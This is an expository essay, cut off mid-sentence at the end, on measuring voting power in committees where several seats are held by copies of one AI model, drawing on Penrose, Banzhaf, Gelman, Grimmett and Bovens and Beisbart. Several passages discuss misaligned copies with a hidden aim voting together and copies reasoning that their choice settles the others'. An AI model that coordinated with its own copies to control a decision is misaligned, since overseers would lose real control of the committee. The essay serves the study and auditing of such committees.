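# Voting power when AI voters are copies of one model

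## Voting power and the assumption of independent voters

Voting power is the probability that changing one vote, with all other votes held fixed, changes the outcome of a ballot. Political scientists and mathematicians developed the measure for bodies such as the United States Electoral College and the Council of Ministers of the European Union, where the number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to how often that member's vote decides the outcome. The measure also applies to committees that include AI voters. However, the usual calculation assumes that voters choose independently of one another, and several of the AI voters may be copies of the same model.

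A nine-seat committee might vote Yes or No on actions such as releasing a payment or installing a software change. It decides by simple majority, so an action goes ahead if at least five members vote Yes. The organisation that runs it has put one AI model in five of the seats and given the other four to people and unrelated models. The standard calculation treats the votes as independent coin flips and assigns every seat the same power. Whether that figure is meaningful for the five seats that share a model depends on how the calculation works.

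### The power of one voter among nine

A vote is decisive if changing it would change the outcome. On the nine-seat committee, a member's vote is decisive only when the other eight split four to four. If they split five to three, or more unevenly, the larger side has already won. A member's voting power is therefore the chance that the other eight split evenly.

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, write the same quantity as the probability that the motion passes if the voter votes Yes minus the probability that it passes if the voter votes No. The other votes have the same distribution in both terms, so the difference measures the effect of changing the vote and leaves out any information the vote might carry about how others are voting. For copies of one model, it therefore measures the effect of changing one copy's vote, not the effect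 of a change to the model that alters every copy's vote at once.

Calculating a member's voting power requires an assumption about how the other eight vote. The usual one is the random voting model, in which every voter decides by an independent fair coin flip. The other eight votes then have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns, and 70 of these have four Yes votes and four No votes. Each member's power is therefore 70/256, or 0.273. The difference formula gives the same result, because the motion passes in 163 of the 256 patterns if the ninth member votes Yes and in 93 if that member votes No.

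Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, set out the general derivation. Let the number of voters be odd, n = 2j + 1, so that each voter faces 2j others. The probability that exactly j of the others vote Yes is

(2j)! / (j! × j!) × (1/2)^(2j)

Here the fraction counts the ways of choosing which j voters say Yes, and the power of one half is the probability of any single pattern. For large numbers one can replace each factorial by Stirling's approximation, k! ≈ √(2πk) × (k/e)^k. Almost everything cancels and 1/√(πj) remains. Since j is close to n/2, the power of one voter among n is approximately

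√(2 / (πn))

The approximation is already good for small committees.

| Voters | Exact power | √(2/(πn)) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.461 |
| 9 | 0.273 | 0.266 |
| 25 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.079 |

Each member's power falls more slowly than the committee grows. In a committee four times as large, each member has about half the power, whereas an equal division of influence would leave a quarter. The nine members' powers add up to about 2.46 rather than one, because several members can be decisive in the same vote. When a vote ends five to four, for example, any one of the five members on the winning side could have reversed the result.

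The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946. According to *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003), writers on collective choice overlooked his work for many years, and the American jurist John Banzhaf independently reinvented the idea in 1965. The measure now usually carries both names.

A rival measure, the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, assumes that the winners of a vote divide a fixed prize, and it defines a voter's power as the share that voter can expect. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most committees decide whether to take an action that has its own consequences for everyone, and have no prize to divide. The nine-seat committee fits Coleman's description. Penrose's measure also requires no pact among the voters. As Felsenthal and Machover put it, voters with similar attitudes to a proposal simply find themselves on the same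 side. Copies of one model could do so without communicating.

A voter's power can also differ greatly from its share of the votes. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can alone, so all three have equal power.

### Power and satisfaction

In this literature, a voter is "satisfied" if it gets the outcome it voted for, whether or not its vote made a difference. Satisfaction and power are easy to confuse because, in the random voting model, the probability of being satisfied is one half plus half the voter's power. On the nine-seat committee, this probability is 0.637.

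The one half is a powerless voter's chance of being on the winning side by luck. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers, the other five members had four or two each, and a proposal needed twelve to pass. Luxembourg had no power because its vote could change the result only if the others' votes in favor totaled eleven, and their total was always even. Yet Felsenthal and Machover count Luxembourg on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible patterns of votes. Penrose obtained his measure by doubling the probability of success and subtracting one, so a powerless voter scores zero.

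That conversion fails when members are not equally likely to vote Yes or No. If 90% of a large committee reliably votes Yes, most members always get what they voted for, but almost none is ever decisive because the proposal would pass without any one of them. The same happens on a committee of nine whose members each vote Yes independently with probability 0.9. A member is satisfied 90% of the time but is decisive only when the other eight split evenly, which happens in 0.46% of ballots. Doubling the satisfaction rate and subtracting one would put the member's power at 0.80, but it is below 0.005.

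*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that the fixed relation between success and decisiveness holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. A simpler identity, which the paper takes from the political theorist Brian Barry, holds in general. It states that success equals decisiveness plus luck, where luck means being on the winning side without having been needed. In the 90% committee, nearly all the success is luck.

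*Success versus decisiveness* argues that satisfaction is the better basis for judging a voting rule, because voters care more about getting the result they want than about having been crucial to it. The argument is strong for member states that fear having unwelcome laws imposed on them. Satisfaction also shows a difference between Yes and No voters that power conceals. If the nine-seat committee required unanimity, a member voting No would always get its way and a member voting Yes would do so in one case out of 256 under random voting, though its power is 1/256 in both cases. However, satisfaction is a poor guide to who controls a committee. Voters who nearly always agree are nearly always satisfied, and their high rate of satisfaction does not indicate what would happen if one of them changed its vote.

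### Goals, and the behaviour of the other voters

A voter's power can be calculated without knowing what that voter wants. In a thought experiment from Felsenthal and Machover, you stand to gain £1 million if a council passes a resolution and lose £1 million if it does not. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members' preferences, and one member offers to sell you its vote. The most you should pay is the member's voting power times £1 million. On the nine-seat committee this is about £273,000, because a vote's value depends on the chance that the other eight members divide evenly. Neither the seller's opinions nor your reasons for wanting the resolution to pass affect this amount.

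A voter's chance of being decisive depends on how the others vote. Some definitions of voting power don't mention probability and simply count the combinations of other votes in which a voter is decisive. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) point out that counting every combination once treats them all as equally likely, an assumption they reject for real elections based on the results. In *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) state that measuring decisiveness requires both the voting rule and a probability distribution over the possible combinations of votes.

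The random voting model makes two assumptions about that distribution: each voter is as likely to vote Yes as No, and each voter's choice is statistically independent of every other's. As Napel notes, these assumptions together exclude both common biases and partial dependencies among voters. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. In the 90% committee, the votes are independent, but Yes and No are not equally likely. If the other eight members instead all follow the result of a single fair coin toss, each still votes Yes half the time, but they never split four against four, so the ninth member has no power.

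Felsenthal and Machover argue that the random voting model is meant to assess a voting rule itself, before anyone knows who will sit on the body or what it will have to decide. Defenders of the model know that it does not describe how people vote. Felsenthal and Machover's argument is that someone who knows neither the voters nor the issues has no reason to think one pattern of votes more likely than another, and so should give every pattern the same probability. The economist Max Albert objected that philosophers had long ago discredited inferring equal probabilities from ignorance. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the well-known contradictions arise in infinite sets of possibilities, while a committee of n voters has only 2ⁿ patterns. They concede to more practical critics that the measure does not give the actual power of known voters on known issues, but they still want it as a benchmark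 for measuring how much the voters' real relations add to or subtract from their power.

This defence works for a constitution whose future voters nobody can foresee. It is much weaker for a committee whose designer has assigned five of nine seats to one model. The score of 0.273 for each seat is still correct as a description of the voting rule, which does not depend on who occupies the seats. But it is no longer a sensible estimate of how often a given seat will decide the outcome, because the designer knows something about how the votes are correlated.

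### Copies, fine-tunes and correlated votes

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and uses them to calculate a reply to some text. An operator can run the same weights many times, on one machine or on thousands. Here, a copy means one running instance of a given set of weights, casting one vote. A fine-tune is a model made by training a base model further, usually on far fewer examples, perhaps to make it better at reviewing contracts. Its weights differ from the base model's, but it starts from everything the base model had learned. A model family consists of a base model, its fine-tunes and its close relatives.

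Copies given the same input can still answer differently. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If Yes has a probability of 70% on some proposal, about six of nine copies will vote Yes and three No, with some variation from one ballot to the next. Operators can turn this randomness down so that the software always picks the most probable text, in which case copies with identical input will nearly always agree. The copies may also have different inputs. An operator can tell one copy to look for security flaws and another to look at costs, or the copies may have received different documents or had different earlier conversations.

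None of this variation makes copies independent. Their random draws are separate, but the probabilities come from the same weights, so the copies share any faults in those weights. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it has aims or dispositions that its developers or overseers do not want. These include the deliberate pursuit of an unwanted goal and trained habits, such as approving any plan that looks complete. A misaligned voter has the same voting power as a well-behaved one in its seat if the other votes follow the same distribution, but a disposition fixed in the weights is present in every copy.

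The standard measure of how closely two votes move together is their correlation, ρ (rho). If both voters' votes vary, ρ is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they vote independently. When each votes Yes half the time, ρ equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, which is the form Gelman and colleagues use. Two such voters who agree on 80% of proposals have a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

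The votes of two copies can be strongly correlated even though each copy makes its own random draw. For example, if each copy votes Yes with probability 0.9 on half of all proposals and 0.1 on the other half, the two agree on any proposal with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the correlation between their votes over all proposals is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The draws are independent on any given proposal, but the votes are correlated across proposals because both copies lean the same way on each one.

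Agreement alone does not establish correlation, though. Consider two unrelated voters who each say Yes to 90% of proposals, whatever the proposal is. They too agree 82% of the time, and their correlation is zero. When voters lean towards one answer, one has to subtract the agreement that the leaning produces by itself. If the voters say Yes with probabilities p and q, the general formula is

ρ = (probability that both vote Yes − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

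For the two unrelated voters, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0. The two copies each vote Yes half the time and both vote Yes with probability 0.41, so the formula gives (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64 again.

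## The power of one copy and the power of the model behind it

When votes are correlated, "the effect of one vote" can mean three different things. Suppose one of the five copies on the nine-seat committee votes Yes. That vote changes the motion's chances by some amount. It is also evidence of how the other copies are voting. And a change to the model that turned this vote into a No would probably turn the other four as well. These three effects are equal in size if all members vote independently and no two share a model. For copies, they can be as far apart as 0.06 and 1.

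The power of a single copy is its voting power in the usual sense, which holds the other copies' votes fixed. Conditional influence is the probability that the motion passes given that the copy voted Yes, minus the probability that it passes given that the copy voted No, so it includes any evidence the copy's vote provides about the other votes. The power of the model is the effect on the outcome of changing what the copies share, which may change all their votes at once.

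### Five copies among nine voters

Suppose the five copies always vote the same way, Yes on half of all proposals and No on the other half. Each of the four outsiders votes by an independent fair coin flip.

A copy's vote is decisive only if the other eight votes split four to four. The other four copies all vote the same way, so an even split requires all four outsiders to vote against them. The probability of this is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 0.0625. Under the random voting model, the probability for the same seat was 0.273, more than four times as high.

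The difference formula of Gelman and colleagues gives the same figure. Suppose one copy's vote is set to Yes and the other votes are left unchanged. Half the time the other four copies vote Yes and the motion passes. The rest of the time they vote No, and the motion passes only if all four outsiders vote Yes. The probability of passing is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16 = 17/32. If the copy's vote is set to No instead, the motion passes only when the other copies and at least one outsider vote Yes, which has probability 1/2 × 15/16 = 15/32. The difference is 2/32, or 1/16.

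This calculation includes cases that never occur on the actual committee, such as one copy voting Yes while the other four vote No. The definition requires them because power counts only the direct effect of changing one vote. Conditional influence also treats the vote as evidence about the other votes, and the result is very different. Given that one copy votes Yes, all five do, and the motion is certain to pass. Given that it votes No, the motion is certain to fail. The copy's conditional influence is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. The two formulas differ only in whether they use "if the copy votes Yes" or "given that the copy votes Yes", and they give the same result for independent voters.

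The power of the model is also 1. Five votes are a majority, so changing all five copies' votes from No to Yes would pass the motion however the outsiders voted. Each outsider has a power of 0 because the other eight votes always include the copies' five identical votes, which decide the result. An outsider's conditional influence is also 0 because its vote carries no information about how the copies voted.

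### What one vote reveals about the others

Geoffrey Grimmett (2018) describes both ways of measuring a single vote in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*. He calls the first, which is the usual voting power, absolute influence, and the second conditional influence.

For a voter who says Yes and No equally often, doubling satisfaction and subtracting one gives conditional influence, even when votes are correlated. The result equals voting power only if the voter votes independently of the others. A copy in the example is always on the winning side, so the result is 1, although the copy's voting power is 0.0625.

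Grimmett also proves that conditional influences under majority rule add up to the expected winning margin, provided that reversing every vote leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the five copies each have a conditional influence of 1 and the four outsiders each have 0, for a total of 5. The copies also win by an average of five votes, because the outsiders' votes for and against them balance out on average. If all nine voted independently at random, the expected margin would be 2.46.

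The quantities can differ even when the copies sometimes disagree. In three cases that Grimmett works out, every voter says Yes with the same probability, which may change from one proposal to the next. On each proposal the voters choose independently, much as copies of one model do when each makes its own random draw. His formulas give the following figures for committees of nine and of 101.

| Shared probability of voting Yes | Power, 9 voters | Conditional influence, 9 voters | Power, 101 voters | Conditional influence, 101 voters |
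|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| Either 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely | 0.171 | 0.389 | 0.0002 | 0.333 |

When the shared probability is either 1/3 or 2/3, a large committee almost always decides the way its members lean. Close votes become so rare that one voter's power shrinks exponentially as the committee grows. Conditional influence stays close to 1/3, because a single Yes is still evidence that the whole committee leans towards Yes.

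The power of the model is the effect of changing the probability of voting yes that all its copies share. If all nine voters are copies and this probability rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the motion's chance of passing rises from 0.145 to 0.855, so the model's power is 0.71. On the same committee, a single copy has a power of 0.17 and a conditional influence of 0.39. Conditional influence is lower than the model's power because one vote is weak evidence of whether the shared probability is 1/3 or 2/3. With 101 copies, the model's power exceeds 0.99.

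Grimmett thinks there is no simple answer to which kind of influence is correct. Absolute influence suits the question of whether an individual could change the result by free will. But that means imagining one person who votes independently of everyone else, and the probability model contains no such person. Conditional influence suits someone who wants to learn about the other votes, but Grimmett warns that it gives very little information about any individual's power. For AI copies, an independent change in one vote is fairly concrete. One copy's random draw may come out differently, its input may contain an error, or an operator may override its vote. The power of a single copy measures how much such an isolated event matters.

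### Committees on which no one is decisive

A copy's power can fall to zero. If one model fills all nine seats and its copies always agree, no copy's vote is decisive. The same is true of any voters who agree often enough. Machover's short workshop paper *Discussion topic* (2007) gives an example from George Wilmers. Five voters decide by simple majority, and at least four of them always agree. The twelve possible divisions are equally likely. Changing one vote can't reverse a majority of four or five, so every voter has zero power.

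Machover, who had defended the random voting model with Felsenthal, calls it absurd to conclude that these voters have no influence over the outcome. Measuring influence by success fails too. He imagines a dictator, whose vote alone decides everything, and a dummy, whose vote never counts, with very similar preferences. They succeed about equally often, but only the dictator has any influence. If one of the four outsiders on the nine-seat committee always voted as the copies do, it would be such a dummy, with a conditional influence of 1 and a power of 0.

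As Machover notes, an independent voter's power is also the rate at which a motion's chance of passing rises with that voter's probability of voting Yes. On a nine-seat committee under random voting, increasing one member's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of passing by 0.1 × 0.273, or about 0.027. If five members are copies that always agree, one copy's probability cannot change unless the others' change with it. Increasing the probability that all five vote Yes from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of passing by the full 0.1.

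Machover leaves the problem open, but he suspects that the usual concept of power is "too individualistic". Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, takes up that suggestion by defining power for groups. A group is critical if, given everyone else's votes, its members could change the outcome by voting differently. The group's power is the probability that it is critical. For the five copies, this probability is 1. It depends only on the votes of people and models outside the group, so correlation among the copies' votes does not affect it.

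Group power is close to the power of the model, but it lets the members vote in any combination, and a change to the model may not be able to produce every combination. Nine copies have a group power of 1 even if the only available change moves their shared probability of voting yes from 1/3 to 2/3, which raises the motion's chance of passing by only 0.71.

Beisbart also gives each individual voter a series of scores, one for each size of group. The score for size three, for example, is the probability that the smallest critical group containing that voter has three members. In Wilmers' example the scores are zero for size one, two-thirds for size two and one-third for size three, so every voter still has some power. On the nine-seat committee, the smallest critical group averages 3 members for a copy and 3.5 for an outsider, a slight difference given that the copies always decide the outcome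 and the outsiders never do. The scores depend only on the number of members, not on how easily a group could change its votes together. Beisbart leaves this out deliberately, since he wants to measure only the opportunities that a voting rule and the other votes provide. The omission is serious for copies, because one change to the weights can change five votes, while two unrelated outsiders need two separate changes.

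### Following the effects of a vote

A voter may also affect the outcome by changing other people's votes. The measure in Bovens and Beisbart's *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (2008) includes this effect but excludes mere correlation between votes. It extends the standard measure, which they call the Banzhaf measure, and reduces to it when voters are independent and equally likely to vote Yes or No.

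The calculation starts from how the voter actually voted. Suppose it was No. That fact is evidence about the other votes, so one first works out their probabilities given the No, and from these the chance that the motion passes. Then one switches the vote to Yes as if by an outside intervention. Any votes that it causes may change with it, and everything else stays as it was. The increase in the motion's chance of passing is the effect of the switch. One repeats the calculation for a voter who said Yes, and averages the two effects according to how often the voter says No and Yes:

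D = P(No) × [Q(pass, had it voted Yes) − P(pass | No)] + P(Yes) × [P(pass | Yes) − Q(pass, had it voted No)]

Here P is an ordinary probability and Q is the probability of what would have happened after the switch. Bovens and Beisbart compare D to the average effect of a medical treatment. Survival rates among patients who chose a treatment can mislead, because those patients may differ from the rest in other ways. To measure the effect, we need to know how the same patients would have done without the treatment.

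Their main example is a court of three judges who decide by majority, named Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg only to make them easier to remember. Each votes Yes half the time, and Ginsburg votes independently of the others. Thomas watches Scalia and votes the same way with probability 0.9. If Thomas votes No, the motion passes only if Scalia and Ginsburg both voted Yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Switching Thomas's vote to Yes does not affect Scalia's. The motion now fails only if Scalia and Ginsburg both voted No, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it passes with probability 0.55. Thomas's influence is therefore 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. If Scalia votes No, the motion also passes with probability 0.05, but switching Scalia to Yes makes Thomas vote Yes with probability 0.9 and raises the chance of passing to 0.95. Scalia's influence is therefore 0.9. Ginsburg's is 0.1, because her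 vote matters only when Scalia and Thomas disagree.

Now suppose that Thomas does not watch Scalia. They still agree nine times in ten, but through a common cause, because they share political views and respond alike to the content of each proposal. Every pattern of votes has the same probability as before, and Thomas's influence is still 0.5 and Ginsburg's is still 0.1. Scalia's influence drops from 0.9 to 0.5, because switching Scalia's vote no longer changes Thomas's. The conditional influences of Scalia and Thomas are both 0.9 in either version of the court, so we cannot use them to tell the two versions apart.

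When votes are correlated only through common causes, a single vote affects the outcome only directly, not by changing other votes. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, prove this for a related measure, the probability that the outcome would have been different had the vote been different. If a vote does not cause any other vote, its causal power equals the ordinary probability that it is decisive, however strongly the votes are correlated. The causal approach therefore gives 0.0625 again for copies that vote separately.

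Bovens and Beisbart consider it reasonable to call Scalia more influential when Thomas shares his views than when Thomas votes independently. They call this the block interpretation of influence and suggest capturing it by dividing each judge's D by the total for the court. With agreement at 0.9, Scalia's share is 0.5/1.1, or 0.45, compared with one-third when all three judges are independent. The share rises only because Ginsburg has lost influence, and nothing Scalia could do by voting has changed. On the nine-seat committee, the same division gives each copy a share of 0.2 and the five copies together a share of 1. This total matches the model's power, but it would still be 1 if each copy's power were a thousand times smaller.

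Another objection is that voting power is supposed to be the power a person has through a vote, and that a judge whom others admire has a different kind of power. Bovens and Beisbart answer that casting a vote, or announcing an intention to cast it, is an event that can affect how others vote, and that political influence in its natural sense includes such effects. Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters less if one reports the two figures separately. A designer comparing voting rules needs the direct effect of a vote, while someone investigating who controls a committee also needs to know who follows whom.

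The causal measure does have a problem when voters agree too reliably. In Wilmers' example, Bovens and Beisbart assume that the five members vote in order and that each is influenced by all who voted earlier. Influence then declines from 2/3 for the first voter to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and finally 0. The fourth voter's value is partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the fifth would respond to a combination of earlier votes that never occurs. Different assumptions about that response give anything between 0 and 1/3. AI agents that speak in turn and nearly always agree would present the same problem, since their records would contain few or no cases of a later agent responding to an earlier one's dissent.

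### Three committees with identical voting records

The measures can be compared on three versions of the nine-seat committee. In each, five members always agree and vote Yes half the time, while four outsiders flip coins. In the first version, the five are copies of a single model. In the second, they run on five different models, and four of them see the fifth's vote and copy it. In the third, five different models with no contact with one another read the same report and vote as its evidence suggests. An auditor who had only the voting records could not tell the three committees apart.

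| Measure | Copies of one model | A leader and four followers | Five readers of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of one vote, all others fixed | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Conditional influence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beisbart's power of the five as a group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bovens and Beisbart's D | 0.0625 | 1 for the leader, 0.0625 for a follower | 0.0625 |
| Power of the model behind one of the votes | 1 | 1 for the leader's model, 0.0625 for a follower's | 0.0625 |

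Any measure that uses only the probabilities of the votes must give identical results for all three committees. Bovens and Beisbart's measure identifies the leader but does not distinguish the copies from the readers, because in both of those committees a common cause produces the agreement and no vote affects another. To change all five of the readers' votes, one would have to change the report, since replacing the model in one seat affects only that seat. Changing all five of the copies' votes would require changing the weights, and if these contain a fault, a more accurate report may not correct it.

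Real copies often share their documents as well as their weights, so a committee may combine these cases. Bovens and Beisbart suggest two ways to find out what causes a correlation between votes. One is to check the order of voting, since Scalia cannot be following Thomas if Thomas always votes after him. The other is to change Scalia's vote experimentally and see whether Thomas's changes, which is barely possible with human judges. In an earlier draft of *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, Bovens and Beisbart (2007) considered the objection that causal information is too much to ask for in practice, and replied that one cannot measure a voter's influence on others without it. Beisbart agrees that causal information is often hard to obtain, and he considers it an advantage that his group measure doesn't require any.

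The objection is weaker for AI voters because an operator can repeat a ballot with one vote overridden, give one copy a different report, or put another model in one seat. If the other members' votes change after the override, they are following that vote. If the copies still agree when their reports differ, but the replacement model doesn't agree with them, the shared weights are the likely cause of the agreement. These tests require access to the system, which an outside auditor may lack.

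### Who can change the model

One objection to speaking of the model's power is that voting power belongs to voters, and no copy can change the model's weights by voting. Had one copy voted No, the other four would still have voted Yes. Bovens and Beisbart, following the philosopher David Lewis, hold the causes of a vote fixed when they ask what would have happened had the vote been different. This rules out the argument that a different vote could only have come from different weights, which would have changed the other copies' votes too.

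The objection is correct about the copies, but people without a seat on the committee can change what the copies share. A developer can replace the model with a new version. A trainer can choose the examples for a fine-tune that the operator then installs in all five seats, and the operator can rewrite an instruction that all five copies receive. Each of these acts may change all five votes at once, but the standard calculation includes only voters, so it assigns no power to the person who performs the act. If training has left the model with a hidden, unwanted aim, a proposal that bears on that aim can also change all five votes together, without anyone intervening or the copies communicating.

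The power of the model does not depend on whether the developer would ever make such a change. Beisbart makes a similar point about groups whose members never in fact vote the same way. He argues that doubting their power commits what the political theorist Peter Morriss called the exercise fallacy, which is to confuse having a power with using it. Morriss himself held that a group's power depends on whether its members can coordinate, a condition that Beisbart sets aside. Their disagreement matters less for copies, because changing the shared weights requires no coordination among them. A developer's control is still imperfect, since retraining may fail to change the intended vote or may change votes on other proposals. A value of 1 for the power of the model measures how far the outcome depends on what the copies share, and it is an upper limit on what a developer could achieve deliberately.

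A copy might nevertheless treat its own choice as settling the choices of the others. If it knows that the other four have the same weights and the same documents, it can infer that the reasoning that leads it to vote Yes will lead them to vote Yes too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so the copy should weigh its vote by its conditional influence, which is 1. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the act count. The copy's vote does not cause the other votes, even though they have a common cause, so its weight is 1/16. The choice between the theories matters when voting carries a penalty. Suppose the copy values passing the motion at 100 points and loses 10 points by voting Yes. On the causal calculation, a Yes vote brings an expected 6.25 points and is not worth casting, while on the evidential calculation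 it brings 100. Causal theorists argue that the other copies' dispositions are already fixed, so this copy's choice cannot alter them. Evidential theorists reply that a copy that votes No for this reason should expect all five to vote No and the motion to fail.

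## Blocs that always vote together

Five copies control a nine-seat committee because they fill most of its seats. A bloc, or set of voters who vote together, can control most decisions with a far smaller share if the other voters are numerous and divided. Lionel Penrose, who proposed the standard measure of voting power, asked how a small resolute group could control a large indifferent one. Uzunova (2021), in *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd*, argues that he developed the measure for questions far beyond voting, including acute social issues of the Cold War. That fits the title of Penrose's 1952 book, *On the objective study of crowd behaviour*.

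In the simplest version of the problem, the members of the resolute group all vote the same way and everyone else decides by an independent fair coin flip. The members may have made a pact or be copies of one model that always give the same answer. The bloc's power is the same in either case, but the power of one member differs.

### The power of a bloc

Suppose that m of n voters form the bloc and that n is odd. Changing the bloc's vote from No to Yes changes the outcome unless one side leads by more than m votes among the voters outside the bloc. The bloc's power is therefore the probability that either side's lead among those voters is smaller than m.

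To find this probability, count each outsider's Yes as +1 and each No as −1. A single coin-flip vote then has mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent votes add up, so the total for n − m outsiders has a standard deviation of √(n − m). Unless the committee is very small, this total roughly follows a normal distribution, and the bloc's power is approximately

2Φ(m / √(n − m)) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

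In a body of 1,001 voters, the outsiders' lead has a standard deviation of about 31 votes. A bloc of 30 has a power of about 0.66 and a bloc of 60 has a power of about 0.95, compared with 0.025 for a single independent voter. The bloc of 60 holds 6% of the votes and gets its way about 97.5% of the time, including votes that would have gone its way anyway. The approximation is also close for a nine-seat committee with three copies, where it gives 0.779 and the exact figure is 50/64, or 0.781.

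A bloc needs enough votes to overcome the typical margin between the outsiders' Yes and No votes, which grows only with the square root of the number of outsiders. The share of votes it needs therefore shrinks as the body grows. Among 1,000,001 voters, a bloc of 2,000 has a power of about 0.95 with 0.2% of the votes. This assumes that the outsiders' votes largely cancel out, and the bloc has less power if their votes are correlated too.

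### Blocs formed by agreement

*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) studies blocs whose members make a binding agreement to vote among themselves first, and then all vote in the committee for whichever side won. Each member's own opinion is still an independent coin flip. A member's opinion changes the committee's decision only if it decides the internal vote and the bloc's votes decide the committee vote. The member's power is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

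Gelman compares four arrangements of nine voters:

| Arrangement | Power of a bloc member | Power of an outsider | Average over all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

In the bloc of three, a member decides the internal vote if the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2. The bloc decides the ballot with probability 50/64, so the member's power is 1/2 × 50/64 = 0.391. An outsider decides the ballot only if four of the other five outsiders oppose the bloc and one sides with it, which has probability 5/32, or 0.156. The bloc of five always decides the ballot, so a member's power there is the probability that the other four split evenly, 6/16. With three blocs of three, a member decides the ballot only if the other two members of its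 bloc disagree and the other two blocs disagree, each of which has probability 1/2.

When nine voters have no blocs, each has a voting power of 0.273. Three of them can raise theirs to 0.391 by forming a bloc, which lowers the other six to 0.156. Those six can recover to 0.250 by forming two blocs of their own, but this also reduces the first three to 0.250, so all nine are worse off than they were with no blocs. They could return to 0.273 by merging into a single bloc of nine, which is the same as having no blocs, but any three would then gain again by making a separate agreement.

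Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, even though all would do better if nobody did. In this unusual version, the selfish act is to cooperate with the other members of a bloc. He conjectures that voters who keep joining and leaving blocs to increase their immediate power will never reach a stable arrangement. A general proof would need assumptions about which changes the voters can make and what they want.

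Blocs also reduce average power in electorates of other sizes. Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How much does a vote count?*, prove that simple majority rule without blocs gives the highest average power under random voting. Their proof covers every rule under which changing a vote from No to Yes never makes a motion less likely to pass. When everyone votes by flipping a fair coin, average power rises with the average number of voters who get the outcome they voted for, and siding with the majority maximizes that number on any ballot. Blocs can make the minority win. If the bloc of five splits three to two in favor and all four outsiders are opposed, the motion passes although six of the nine voters are against it.

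Nesting blocs within blocs reduces each voter's power further. Gelman and Katz consider 6,561 voters in groups of three, with the groups themselves in groups of three, and so on for eight levels. Each voter's power is 1/256, compared with about 1/102 under a simple majority vote.

### The best size for an agreed bloc

A larger bloc decides more ballots, but each member has less say over how it votes. For a bloc of m, a member's internal power is approximately √(2/(πm)), so Gelman approximates the member's power in the committee by

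√(2/(πm)) × (2Φ(m / √(n − m)) − 1)

While the bloc is small, its power grows roughly in proportion to its size, m, which more than makes up for each member's loss of power within the bloc. Once m is well above √n, where n is the total number of voters, the bloc wins nearly every time and a new member mainly dilutes the influence of the others. For large n, a member's power is greatest when m is about 1.4√n. It is then about 0.57/n^(1/4), compared with 0.80/n^(1/2) for a voter in a body without blocs. With 1,001 voters, the best size is about 44 or 45, and membership raises a voter's power from 0.025 to about 0.10.

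If everyone joins a bloc, the advantage disappears. When the blocs are large and numerous, each voter's power is about 2/(π√n), or 0.64/√n, which is a fifth less than if nobody had formed a bloc.

Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, calculate exact voting power in a legislature of 100 members with a single bloc. Members of the bloc have the most power, 0.188 each, when there are 13 of them. In a larger bloc, each member has less power than that, but still far more than they would have outside the bloc. An independent member has almost no power once the bloc has more than about 20 members.

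A rival bloc changes the bloc size that gives each member the most power. That size is 31 against a rival bloc of 20 and 49 against one of 40. When both blocs are large and of similar size, each reduces the other's power, and an independent member can have more power than a member of either. For example, if a nine-seat committee has two blocs of four, any two of the three parties can pass a motion, so the ninth voter has a power of 0.5. If the blocs are formed by agreement and settle internal ties by a coin flip, each of their members has a power of 0.1875.

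### Copies have no internal vote

If three of the nine voters are copies that always agree, the model behind them has a power of 0.781 and each outsider has 0.156, the same as with a bloc of three formed by agreement. However, a single copy has a power of 15/64, or 0.234, compared with 0.391 for a member of the agreed bloc.

When two members of an agreed bloc disagree, the third member's opinion determines how all three vote. Changing one copy's vote, however, changes only that vote, which is decisive only if exactly four of the six outsiders vote against the other two copies. This has probability 15/64.

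The contrast is greater when three different models each fill three seats. If the copies of each model always agree, no single copy's vote is ever decisive, because the other eight votes come in groups of two, three and three, which cannot split evenly. Each model still has a power of 0.5, because it decides the ballot whenever the other two disagree. Under Gelman's internal votes, each of the nine voters would have a power of 0.250.

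The following figures are for a body of 1,001 voters, where the outsiders' power is the same whether the bloc consists of copies or was formed by agreement:

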